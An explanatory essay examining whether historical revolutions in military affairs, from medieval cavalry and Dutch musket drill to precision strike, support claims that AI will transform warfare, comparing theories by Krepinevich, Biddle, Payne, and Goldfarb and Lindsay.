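# Do past revolutions in military affairs support the claim that AI will transform warfare?

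## What a revolution in military affairs is and what is claimed for AI

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a combination of new technology, new operating concepts and new organization that makes the earlier way of fighting uncompetitive. Historians and defense analysts use the idea to explain why some armed forces have outclassed others with similar equipment. Some strategists now apply it to artificial intelligence, which they expect to change warfare as sharply as gunpowder or the aircraft carrier did. Many historians and political scientists doubt this, arguing that new weapons have mattered less than how forces use them, organize and train. Both camps argue from past cases, so their conclusions depend heavily on how a revolution is defined and who decided which cases qualify.

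### From early modern Europe to the Pentagon

The term entered historical debate in 1955, when Michael Roberts gave his inaugural lecture at Queen's University Belfast. Parker (2022) recounts in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* that Roberts saw four linked changes in Europe between 1560 and 1660. Firepower replaced the lance and pike. Armies grew, tenfold in some states. Commanders needed new strategies to bring these larger armies into action, and war on this scale placed a heavier burden on politics and society.

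Geoffrey Parker at first criticized the military revolution thesis, pointing out in *The "Military Revolution," 1560–1660—a Myth?* (1976) that armies grew partly for reasons outside the art of war. His 1988 book, *The Military Revolution*, extended the thesis to navies and overseas empire. He argued that innovations on land and sea set off a cycle of challenge and response among European rivals, and that by 1775 these innovations had allowed fairly small groups of Europeans to control over a third of the world's land. Critics disputed the dates, with some finding the main innovations already in the Middle Ages and others asking how a revolution could last three centuries. Parker now answers with a model from paleontology, in which short bursts of radical change interrupt long periods of slow adaptation.

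By the mid-1970s, Soviet officers counted two "military-technical revolutions" in the twentieth century and were beginning to discuss a third, according to Watts (2011), in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*. Motor vehicles, airplanes and chemical weapons had started the first during the First World War, and atomic bombs and ballistic missiles had started the second at the end of the Second World War. *Marshal Ogarkov and The New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald, 1987) follows the reasoning of Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977. He reasoned that nuclear war was no longer a usable instrument of policy, because either superpower could answer a first strike with ruinous retaliation, and that accurate conventional missiles were taking over tasks and targets once reserved for nuclear ones. In 1984 he predicted that such weapons would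 raise the destructive potential of conventional arms at least tenfold. Soviet writers used the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for sensors, automated command and precision missiles linked so that a force could find and hit targets deep in enemy territory.

Soviet theorists did most of the thinking about this technology, although the United States was building most of it. Andrew Marshall noticed this as head of the Office of Net Assessment, which compares the long-term military prospects of the United States and its rivals for the Pentagon. In 1991 he asked Andrew Krepinevich, then an Army officer, to judge whether the Soviets were right. The assessment circulated in July 1992 and reached the public a decade later as Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*. Krepinevich concluded that a revolution had probably begun and might need another one or two decades. Readers kept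 equating the term "military-technical revolution" with gadgets, so in 1993 Marshall started writing "revolution in military affairs" instead. Watts reports that Marshall expected technology to be the least important element once the revolution matured. Marshall was also more tentative than many who took up his phrase. In a May 1994 memorandum, excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), he called the coming revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture".

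### The four components

Krepinevich's definition has four parts: technological change, new military systems (weapons and equipment that use the technology), operational innovation (a new idea of how to fight with those systems), and organizational adaptation (which covers the units, commands and careers that carry out the idea). In his 1994 *National Interest* essay, *Cavalry to Computer*, he added that each part is necessary but none is sufficient, and that together they often raise military effectiveness by an order of magnitude or more.

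Blitzkrieg is the standard example. In 1940 the French and British armored forces roughly equaled the German ones in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But only the Germans had worked out how to combine these tools and had built the organization to do it, and they conquered France in six weeks.

Richard Hundley, writing for RAND in 1999, defined a revolution as a change that makes some core skill of a dominant power obsolete or creates a new one. Such a change need not involve a tenfold gain in anything. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, whom Watts cites as the main dissenter, argues that no period since 1918 meets any of the proponents' definitions, at least in conventional war.

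Krepinevich also changed his own list. In 1992 he counted at least two revolutions in the twentieth century and probably two in the nineteenth. Two years later he counted as many as ten since the fourteenth. He first described the machine gun as helping to make a revolution, along with the airplane, the submarine and the dreadnought battleship, but later treated it as a late refinement of an older revolution in land warfare. Historians often reclassify things, and this doesn't by itself invalidate the concept, but anyone who compares AI with "past RMAs" should say which list they mean.

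### Two pairs of terms that writers often mix up

An RMA is smaller than a military revolution. The historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray reserve the larger term for upheavals that "recast society and the state as well as military organizations" (quoted in Hoffman's *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*). Their examples include the French Revolution, with its mass conscription, and the Industrial Revolution. Murray's *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West* treats RMAs as parts of these larger changes. Krepinevich, confusingly, uses "military revolution" for what most defense analysts call an RMA. The distinction matters for AI because AI could remake economies and governments without much changing how a brigade attacks a trench, and the reverse is also possible.

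The other pair, the nature and the character of war, comes from readers of Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist. In Hoffman's summary, war's nature is what makes it war: it is violent, it sets opposing wills against each other, and politics drives it. Its character is how people fight in a given period, which changes constantly. These terms are used inconsistently too. Krepinevich defined the "nature of warfare" in 1992 as how forces organize, equip and employ themselves, then gave almost the same definition for the "character of warfare" in 1994. A claim in an older text that the nature of war is changing may therefore mean only that armies will fight differently.

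### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim about AI is that it improves existing forces without changing the pattern of operations. An analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached this conclusion after assessing each of Krepinevich's four components. The analyst found rapid but uneven technological change and some new systems, most of them immature. Operating concepts in the United States and China still centered on familiar elements such as long-range fires and maneuver, and neither country had reorganized its forces around AI. The essay is undated, and its low assessment of the technology is based on an earlier generation of models. Its findings about concepts and organization do not depend on how good the models are, so only newer evidence about armed forces can overturn them.

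In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, makes the stronger claim that an RMA is under way. He points to accurate weapons cheap enough for mass use, the difficulty of maneuver under constant observation, and the speed with which both sides in Ukraine adapt. But the revolution he describes relies mainly on drones under human control, and he calls the role of autonomy growing "but still uneven", so his account only partly supports the claim of an AI revolution. The military historian Hew Strachan comes closer to making that claim in *War and Technology* (2026). He writes that technology has so far changed battles without overturning the principles of war, but he thinks that software for coordinating operations across land, sea, air and other domains, and the prospect of general AI, may now amount to a real revolution. He includes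 tactical nuclear weapons among the few other technologies that may qualify.

The strongest claim is that AI will change what war is. According to Hoffman, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, told a conference in 2017 that he had begun to believe AI would "change the nature of war". In reply, Hoffman draws on Clausewitz's account of war as an interplay of passion, chance and political purpose. Hoffman argues that new weapons can shift the weight of each element, but that war remains politically directed violence full of friction. After generative AI arrived, he revisited the question with D'Amelio in *AI's impact on war's enduring nature* (2023), and they still found that AI changes war's nature only in degree.

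That seems right, but it may settle less than it appears to. If war has a political purpose by definition, no weapon could change its nature, and Work's claim fails regardless of the evidence from battlefields. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) offers a more useful version of the worry, criticizing futurists for imagining the weapons of tomorrow in the wars of today. The political setting of war might shift, either because of AI or because of something that drives both AI and the shift. Evidence could bear on that possibility, but it would be evidence about states and societies, and so about a military revolution in the larger sense.

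The discontinuity case is the argument that AI will change warfare abruptly and fundamentally. For it to hold, AI must bring about at least an RMA; improving the kinds of forces that exist today would not be enough.

### Drones, software and autonomous weapons

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "AI". Freedman (2023) writes in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* that "there is no single AI technology". Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, calls AI a family of general-purpose technologies, comparable in that respect to electricity, which has many uses and brings benefits only as other things change around it. People tend to confuse three military products in particular.

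A drone is an uncrewed vehicle. Many of the drones over Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera and which can work without AI. Decision-support software merges sensor data and helps people find and process targets, but it may not control any weapon. One example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and American and NATO staffs use. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such a weapon need not fly or be new, and Hoffman mentions a German torpedo from the Second World War that homed in on sound.

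Writers regularly use evidence about drones in arguments about AI. Greenwood's *What Military Revolution?* argues that drones and AI together fall short of an RMA. Its chief battlefield statistic, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, is that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets in 2024, which Greenwood blames on jamming, weather, terrain and operator error. These failures are fair evidence against hand-flown drones but weak evidence against AI. They could even support the case for AI, since one attraction of autonomy is that a machine can keep operating after jamming has cut its radio link. Enthusiasts make the same mistake when they cite Ukraine's drone production as proof that AI has transformed war.

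Drones and AI are connected, since a force that already flies millions of drones can add autonomy to them once it works. But that connection is still an unsettled forecast. In the October 2026 podcast *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, Horowitz, Pettyjohn and Jensen were still discussing whether a revolution is happening now, and whether it is "just about drones and AI or something more".

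### Four tests

The definitions above yield four questions that one can put to any candidate revolution, old or new.

**Does the old way of fighting stop working?** In a real RMA, Zagorodnyuk argues, forces that keep to established methods become unable to compete, not just less efficient. Old weapons may still be needed, as artillery and armor are in Ukraine. Knox and Murray offer a thought experiment, which Parker repeats. A battalion commander from 1914, placed on the Western Front in the summer of 1918, would hardly have understood what he saw, but one from 1918 could have grasped the ideas behind the fighting of 1940, 1944 or even 1991. The equivalent test for AI is whether an officer trained in 2020 would be lost on a battlefield of 2026, and whether AI would be the reason.

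**Do outcomes change?** This is hard to judge because people disagree about the measure. At a workshop that Marshall's office sponsored in 2009, some participants thought the precision-strike revolution was well advanced. They could cite the share of guided munitions in American air campaigns against Iraq, which rose from about 8 percent in 1991 to about 65 percent in 2003. Watts reports that Marshall disagreed. Marshall thought the campaigns had used more efficient versions of traditional methods against weak opponents, and that only a conflict with an enemy who had its own precision weapons would show what the new warfare looked like. People also disagree about what a stalemate shows. Greenwood counts the lack of a decisive breakthrough in Ukraine as evidence against a revolution, but Krepinevich included the American Civil War among his cases because warfare changed even though neither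 side gained a major advantage.

**Do doctrine and organization change?** Doctrine is an armed force's official teaching on how it fights. Marshall concluded from the 1920s and 1930s that the forces that did well early in the next war had already developed concepts, reorganized and trained. Contracts and demonstrations are poor evidence of such changes compared with new kinds of unit, new career paths and rewritten manuals.

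Krepinevich defines a revolution in military affairs by the size of the change, not its speed. In his National Interest essay, he estimates that the shift from wooden sailing ships to steel dreadnoughts took roughly half a century, and that the one to nuclear weapons, with their missiles and doctrine, took about fifteen years. Speed has to be considered for AI because advocates of the discontinuity case predict an abrupt break. A transformation that took until the 2060s could fully meet Krepinevich's definition and still leave armed forces decades to adjust.

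## Theories of what changes warfare

Whether one expects AI to change warfare abruptly depends on what one thinks decides battles. If the quality of weapons and information decides them, a technology that improves both could quickly overturn the military order. Another view emphasizes force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics by which an armed force uses its people and equipment. On this view, a new machine changes little until somebody learns to fight with it. Other scholars look at individual decisions and ask which parts of them a machine can take over.

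### The case for a break

Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, builds an ambitious argument for discontinuity on the observation that people armed with muskets, tanks or bombers still had to decide how to use them. Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, suggests that strategy may have had just two revolutions. The first came some 100,000 years ago, when humans acquired language, empathy and the capacity to reflect on themselves, which became the foundations of strategy. The second is under way now, as AI takes strategy beyond human minds. Gunpowder, steam and tanks changed the look of war between the two, but surprise and concentrating force in one place still gave an advantage.

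Nuclear weapons are the hard case for this view. Bernard Brodie, later a leading American nuclear strategist, reportedly said on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the bomb was revolutionary because a country could lose a war and still annihilate the winner, so states came to rely on threatening to punish an attack instead of blocking it. Payne replies that states used both methods before and after 1945. He adds that fear, misperception and the judgment of risk shaped nuclear crises as they had earlier ones. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy acted deliberately but not much like the perfectly rational player in game theorists' models. The bomb raised the stakes of human decisions, but AI could take over some of them, and in this respect Payne considers nuclear weapons less revolutionary than AI.

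Payne therefore expects a machine that acts fast and with the initiative to favor the attacker. Defenders tend to be strong partly because people fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, and the machine would not share that habit. He also expects small differences in quality to matter enormously. A crude nuclear arsenal like North Korea's can still deter a superpower, but the better of two military AI systems should beat the other comprehensively, all else being equal.

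Much of Payne's argument depends on AI being unlike humans. In 2018 the leading examples were programs that had mastered Go and made moves no human player would have considered. Today's language models learned from human writing and may have picked up human habits, so the claim that they don't overvalue what they hold needs evidence. Payne's more basic point, that a system that drafts plans becomes part of decision-making in a way that a rifle doesn't, doesn't depend on that difference. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, restates this point for current systems in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), arguing that AI can affect how people interpret their purposes and which alternatives they consider, as well as the means they have.

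Another argument for a break concerns speed. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) observe in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* that the United States still plans operations with a staff system about 200 years old, while AI agents can sense, decide and act in milliseconds. Where a split second decides who survives, each side has a reason to automate, and neither can safely refrain if the other does. Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college, quoted in Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds*, foresees a "singularity" at which combat moves too fast for the human brain and people must hand most decisions to machines. The retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain call a similar prospect "hyperwar". The fundamental problem, according to *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is how people would keep control of such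 a war.

Faster decisions help only where deciding is the slow step, though. It clearly is in missile defense, where an engagement lasts seconds, but a brigade waiting for ammunition gains much less. In Ukraine in 2022, faster targeting would have used up the available shells sooner. The historian Eliot Cohen, in his introduction to Jones and Daniels's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025), recalls that American factories that year made only somewhat more 155 mm artillery shells in a month than Ukraine fired in a day.

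Scharre's more interesting version of the argument concerns coordination. Armies put roughly seven to fourteen soldiers in a squad, three or four squads in a platoon, and three to five platoons in a company, because a commander can't direct a hundred subordinates at once. Software doesn't have this limit, so it could coordinate thousands of vehicles that scatter under attack and converge to strike, each adjusting to what the others do. If this worked on a large scale, the hierarchy of platoons, companies and battalions might become a hindrance. Such swarming is a good candidate for an RMA, but Scharre thought it was probably decades away, if it came at all. In most of the mass drone attacks he knew of, the drones were launched together but didn't cooperate.

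Skill built into software can also be copied at almost no cost. An army may spend twenty years producing a good operations officer, who then retires. Once a model is trained to do part of that officer's work, another headquarters can have it the same day. Smith argues in Military Strategy Magazine that analysis which used to require specialists and large institutions is coming within reach of many more people and organizations. Cohen's introduction to Jones and Daniels similarly forecasts that AI-enabled long-range attack will largely, though not completely, level the field. Writing after the American conflict with Iran, Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups fight more effectively than their size would suggest.

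Payne, by contrast, expected technical barriers to favor advanced industrial societies such as the United States, Europe and perhaps China. So writers who agree that AI will transform war disagree about whom it will help. They may be thinking of different costs, since developing a leading model is expensive but copying an existing one is cheap. Who benefits then depends on whether the second-best model is good enough to fight with, and it isn't if Payne is right about how much small differences in quality matter.

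### How fast AI is improving

Advocates of discontinuity can also point to how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software work. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

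A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year, far faster than anything in the history of weapons. As a rough measure of firepower, Scharre uses the number of shots defenders could fire at each soldier advancing over open ground. That number rose from about two in Napoleon's time to about 200 by 1916. This hundredfold increase took around a century, or about fifteen years per doubling. At its present rate, METR's measure would rise a hundredfold in two years. But the two quantities are very different. Shots per attacker describe something that happens in a battle, while nobody has worked out how much combat power an army gets from a model that can finish a 27-hour programming task.

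METR's time horizon trend looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual testers could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's rate is therefore safer to rely on than the exact number of hours.

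AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

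For military purposes, the kind of task matters more than these details. Developers can train a model intensively on problems where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. This is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes poor results on two vaguer tasks: METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning an attack involves both kinds of task. Software can check whether the trucks carry enough fuel, but whether the plan is good becomes clear only once the enemy responds.

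Armed forces improve more slowly than the AI models they buy. Officers take years to write doctrine and train people in it, and a manual written for one generation of models may be out of date before they finish. How long a military takes to adopt an innovation also depends on what Michael Horowitz calls adoption capacity, the money and organizational flexibility that the innovation requires.

### Biddle's modern system

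Stephen Biddle bases his dissent from the idea of RMAs on a well-developed theory of how armies succeed or fail at controlling territory in medium- and high-intensity land warfare. He judges armies by whether they can destroy the enemy while preserving their own forces, whether they can take and hold ground, and how long this takes. The theory doesn't cover terrorism, naval war or cyberattacks, so AI could revolutionize any of them without refuting it.

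Biddle's explanation begins with the growing deadliness of weapons, which he considers the main technological fact of the battlefield since at least 1900. By 1914, moving a large body of troops in the open was already suicidal. Scharre reports that Britain lost 19,000 men on the first day of the Somme in 1916. Biddle thinks later inventions have mainly extended the distance at which exposed troops can be killed.

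By 1918, armies had found ways to survive and move under this fire, a set of methods Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers use woods, buildings and folds in the ground for cover and concealment, and they spread out so that one shell can't hit many of them. Some suppress the defenders, firing to keep their heads down, while others move. Small units choose their own routes instead of advancing in a line. Infantry, armor and artillery protect one another. For example, infantry can clear missile crews out of a wood while tanks destroy the machine guns that would otherwise stop the infantry.

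On a larger scale, the system has defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold reserves behind them, so that attackers who break through the front line run into fresh troops. Attackers thin out their forces on quiet sectors to mass at a chosen point, which Biddle calls differential concentration. All these methods depend on each other, because dispersed troops must be able to act on their own initiative to fight effectively, and moving troops need suppressive fire to survive.

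Many armies never master this. Dispersed soldiers are out of their officers' sight, so they need long training and sergeants who can think for themselves. Rulers who fear a coup may not want capable junior leaders or units that cooperate easily. Defense in depth can mean giving up towns near the border, which most governments would find hard to justify to the people living there. Biddle argues that these obstacles are as much political and social as military, so a country can't overcome them by buying better equipment.

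This is why he expects new weapons to widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies while changing little between skilled ones. Suppose two armies have 1,000 vehicles each, and the unskilled army leaves 500 exposed during a battle while the skilled army leaves 50. If the enemy's weapons destroy a fifth of the exposed vehicles, the unskilled army loses 100 and the skilled one loses 10. A new missile that destroys three-fifths raises those losses to 300 and 30, so the gap grows from 90 vehicles to 270. But when two skilled armies fight each other, each loses 3 percent of its vehicles instead of 1 percent, and the battle changes little.

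Biddle treats numbers the same way, since a larger army has to survive long enough for its size to matter. He argues that analysts who looked only at equipment overrated the Iraqi army of 1991 and would have underrated the North Vietnamese army of 1965 to 1972. His theory also helps explain why the tank's reputation has changed so much. Many observers declared the tank finished after guided missiles destroyed so many in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, but by the mid-1990s they were calling the American M1 invincible because Iraq had destroyed hardly any. Biddle has since argued that the fighting in Ukraine fits his theory too. Statistical tests are needed to show how well it fits battle records in general.

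The theory could fail if AI made skilled armies much easier to find. In the invented example, the skilled army's advantage depends on exposing only 50 vehicles. If AI sifted data from thousands of cheap sensors and found 400, the same missile would destroy 240, and skill would no longer offer much protection. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), writing for RAND, name hiding versus finding as one of four competitions that AI could reshape, along with quantity versus quality, centralized versus decentralized command, and attack versus defense in cyberspace. Scharre expects hiding to get harder, which would make camouflage and decoys more valuable. But decoys also reduce exposure, so even if Scharre is right, armies might keep the modern system and add some new techniques. The theory would be refuted only if finding consistently beat hiding, even against people who are good at hiding.

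### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, also doubt that machines will push people out of war, but for a different reason. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they divide any decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, as software does when it labels a blurred shape in a photograph as a rocket launcher. Judgment means settling what matters and how much, such as how many civilian deaths would make destroying the launcher unjustified.

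Machine learning has made prediction easier. When a product gets cheaper, people want more of what they use with it, so cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Easier prediction similarly increases the demand for good data and human judgment. If an army's software produces ten times as many possible targets, people must decide ten times as often whether the data are reliable and the target is worth hitting.

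Whether a machine can take over a task depends on the data available and how hard the judgment is. Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so machines can do a lot of the work alone. Strategy and command have neither, so people keep their advantage. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people and machines to work together. They consider it risky to use machines when the goal is clear but the data is poor. For example, an autonomous weapon with precise instructions and unreliable images may fire on civilians or friendly troops.

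Goldfarb and Lindsay also see a historical pattern in automation. Engines and artillery mechanized action, then computers and communications networks automated the collection and distribution of data, and now AI is automating prediction. Each time, people moved to other parts of the process. Guided munitions, for example, let smaller forces do more damage, but the headquarters that directed them grew. They expect AI to make military organizations more complex again, with more coordination and a need for more educated people. Even a corporal may have to understand local politics and know when to distrust the software.

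If one side's AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. It can poison the data, adopt tactics that the training data didn't cover, or put its forces where attacking them would cause a scandal. It can also target the other side's judgment by spreading disinformation or trying to divide an alliance. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022), the longer version of the argument, concludes that war with AI will bring uncertainty, organizational friction and chronic controversy. This is almost the opposite of Payne's expectation that better AI will let attackers overwhelm their opponents.

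The theory's weak point is that "judgment" can mean two things. One is the choice of ends, such as what a government is willing to kill people for. A machine might propose an answer, but the decision is political and someone has to be responsible for it. The other is skill in messy situations, such as sensing that a village is suspiciously quiet. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before large language models came into wide use, and they described the AI of the time as a family of prediction tools. Whether machines can acquire this second kind of judgment is an empirical question, and the METR tests found models still short of people in late 2026. If models do acquire it, the economic argument changes, because more plentiful prediction would still raise the demand for such judgment, but machines could help meet that demand and it would no longer be scarce.

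### Could AI supply the skill?

Biddle's theory could support the claim that AI will transform warfare. If force employment decides battles, a technology that improves planning and coordination could matter more than any weapon. Skeptics usually use the theory to argue that new technology will disappoint because only force employment matters. But a tank gave an army something new to coordinate, while planning software might help it work out how to coordinate. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in which an AI system had to build courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff draws up for its commander. National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* likewise argues that future advantage will come less from sensors and faster weapons than from controlling the environment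 in which people make decisions.

This is a serious challenge to the skeptics because it accepts their premise. Its strength depends on which parts of the modern system can be supplied by software. Software should be good at scheduling problems, such as timing an artillery barrage to lift just as the infantry arrives or, if the data are right, choosing which quiet sectors can spare troops. It could also advise a squad leader on covered routes, given good maps and a working device. But it can't make frightened people get up and run between two ditches, and it can't replace the months of practice that let them do it together. Giving infantry tablets wouldn't remove this problem, though replacing them with uncrewed vehicles would.

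AI might also get around some of the political obstacles. A dictator who doesn't trust colonels to act independently may be more willing to trust software. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that when leaders can specify their judgments in advance, automation gives them a reason to concentrate decisions at the top and have machines carry out the orders. A suspicious regime could then get some of the benefits of delegation without creating capable officers who might turn on it. This would work only in situations the regime foresaw, and wars produce many that no one foresees. Still, one of Biddle's reasons why unskilled armies stay unskilled may not be permanent.

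So Biddle's premise is consistent with at least three futures. If weak armies gain the most from planning software, the gap between them and skilled armies will narrow, contrary to his forecast. Skilled armies may instead use the same software better, because they already have officers who can recognize a bad plan, and then the gap will widen as he expects. Or machines may make possible a way of fighting that no human staff could direct, such as Scharre's large-scale swarming. Force employment would still decide battles, but the modern system would be obsolete and the RMA would be real.

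One reply from skeptics is that the enemy can adapt, both by changing tactics and by attacking the software's inputs and connections. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the American military to assume that most of its future operations will take place where connectivity is poor or nonexistent. A planning system that needs a distant data center would be unreliable there. The Russian analyst Vasily Kashin expects no "AI revolution", according to Kommersant's *Развитие ИИ может способствовать широкому применению ядерного оружия* (2026), a summary of his column. He regards AI and drones as part of a larger transformation and notes that factories are already mass-producing weapons against drones, including lasers, microwave weapons and automated guns.

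Adaptation takes time, however, and the side that needs to adapt may not have enough. European armies took three and a half years to develop tactics for the firepower of the First World War, with terrible losses, whereas France was defeated in six weeks in 1940. Opponents eventually adapt, which is a good reason to doubt that any AI advantage would be permanent, but the advantage could still last long enough to win a war. If AI helps armies to adapt, the side with better AI may stay ahead. Both sides could also adapt so thoroughly that the battlefield becomes unrecognizable, which is one of the signs of an RMA.

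The other reply is that organizations still have to change before they benefit. Enthusiasts often concede this. Jensen and Strohmeyer want the United States to replace its staff structure because they don't think agents will help much inside the old one. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks the American military must get past, using autonomous drones as the example. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, a journal article about planning, calls for changes to doctrine, organization, training, leadership and infrastructure, even for a tool that would only assist human planners. Even a large AI advantage in planning may not win a war if the strategy is poor. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, cites the AI-aided air campaign against Iran as an example.

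The second reply seems stronger because it rests on a regular pattern in how institutions work, whereas the first depends on who adapts faster in a particular war. But the second reply is only about how soon AI could transform warfare. An armed force that has to reorganize before it benefits from AI may still reorganize, and one that is losing a war has a strong incentive to do it quickly.

### What one would observe

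Some observations wouldn't help us choose between these theories. Biddle would expect well-trained armies to get more out of AI than badly trained ones, and so would Goldfarb and Lindsay, so finding this wouldn't favor either theory. Heavy spending on military AI fits every view, including the view that the money is wasted. The table lists observations that would be more useful for this. It splits the discontinuity case in two because its advocates disagree about who benefits, and it has a separate row for the idea that AI supplies force employment to armies that lack it.

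| Theory | Who gains most | When two capable armies meet | Inside headquarters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best AI dominates (Payne) | States with the leading systems | A small edge in AI produces lopsided victories, especially for attackers | Flatter hierarchies, and fewer people in fast decisions | A clear lead in AI, with other things equal, repeatedly ends in stalemate |
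| AI levels the field (Scharre, and Cohen in Jones and Daniels) | Smaller states and armed groups | Rich armies lose much of their accustomed advantage | Small organizations plan attacks that once needed large staffs | Weak forces get the same tools and do no better against strong ones |
| Force employment decides (Biddle) | Armies that have mastered the modern system | Little change in results, with cover and dispersion still protecting troops | Training and doctrine explain results better than software does | Skilled, well-hidden troops suffer as badly as exposed ones |
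| Judgment becomes scarcer (Goldfarb and Lindsay) | Forces with good data, educated personnel and clear aims | Long, ambiguous wars, with attacks on data and political cohesion | Larger and more complicated staffs | Staffs shrink sharply and make decisions at least as good |
| AI supplies force employment | Poorly trained armies with good software | The side with better planning software wins more often, even with similar weapons | Machines draft and coordinate plans that people used to make | Poorly trained armies use the software and repeat their old mistakes |

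## Case histories of past military revolutions

One way to test these theories is to find forces that had the same weapon and got different results. If two armies own similar tanks and one routs the other, the tank can't be the whole explanation. Historians and defense analysts have made such comparisons for firearms, armored warfare and aircraft carriers, and most conclude that doctrine and organization mattered more than hardware. The details are often more complicated than the short versions used in debates about AI. The choice of cases is also a problem, because people usually call something a revolution only after it has worked.

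### Medieval cavalry

Mounted warriors dominated western European battlefields for much of the Middle Ages, and older histories credited the stirrup. It steadied the rider, letting him hold a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse behind it. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) draw on the military historians Jeremy Black and Stephen Morillo to argue against this explanation. The stirrup reached Europe sometime between the sixth and tenth centuries, but well-trained infantry kept beating horsemen who used it. Anglo-Norman knights often dismounted to fight.

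Black argues instead that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". A cavalry charge worked mainly through fear. Riders had trouble with foot soldiers who stayed in a dense block, but could easily kill those who panicked and scattered. Infantry needed drill to stand firm, and that required a government that could assemble and pay large numbers of men. The western Roman Empire had been able to do this. After it collapsed, feudal lords could support a few horsemen who owed them personal service, but not thousands of drilled infantry. Once the Swiss cantons raised disciplined foot soldiers again, their pikemen defeated mounted elites with a formation much like Alexander's Macedonian phalanx.

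This is a good argument against the stirrup, but it works better for western Europe than for Eurasia as a whole. Mongol horsemen defeated Chinese states that had large paid armies, so bad infantry can't explain every period when cavalry dominated. The Swiss also changed their equipment, relying more on long pikes after their halberdiers suffered badly at Arbedo in 1422. Swiss institutions enabled infantry to hold a line, which the pike made much harder to charge. Salinas and LeVay use the analogy to argue that drones look decisive in Ukraine partly because the armies there maneuver badly.

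### From handguns to Dutch drill

Handguns and small cannon appeared on European battlefields in the mid-fourteenth century, and armies took generations to work out how to fight with them. Soldiers reloading matchlocks were nearly defenseless, and a horseman could cover a lot of ground in that time. To protect them, Spain organized its best infantry from the 1530s into tercios, large units in which pikemen kept cavalry away while men with firearms shot from the flanks and corners.

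In the 1590s Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army, and his cousin William Louis made up for the musket's slow rate of fire by lining up musketeers in ranks. The front rank fired and walked to the rear to reload, and the next rank stepped up. If reloading takes a minute and there are ten ranks, the unit can fire a volley every six seconds, though no individual shoots any faster. This only works if frightened men perform the same movements in the same order, so the Dutch drilled constantly. A manual of 1607 broke handling a musket into more than forty postures. The Dutch also used smaller battalions with more officers, and they paid their soldiers fairly regularly, while Spain's army in the Netherlands mutinied over pay dozens of times.

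The battlefield record only partly supports the view that better organization gave the Dutch a clear advantage over Spanish armies with similar muskets. The Dutch beat the Spanish at Nieuwpoort in 1600 but gained little from it, and Spain took the Dutch city of Breda in 1625. At Nördlingen in 1634, Spanish infantry helped destroy a Swedish army that had developed the Dutch methods further. The older Spanish system stayed competitive for forty years after the Dutch reforms, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of revolution that requires the old way of fighting to stop working.

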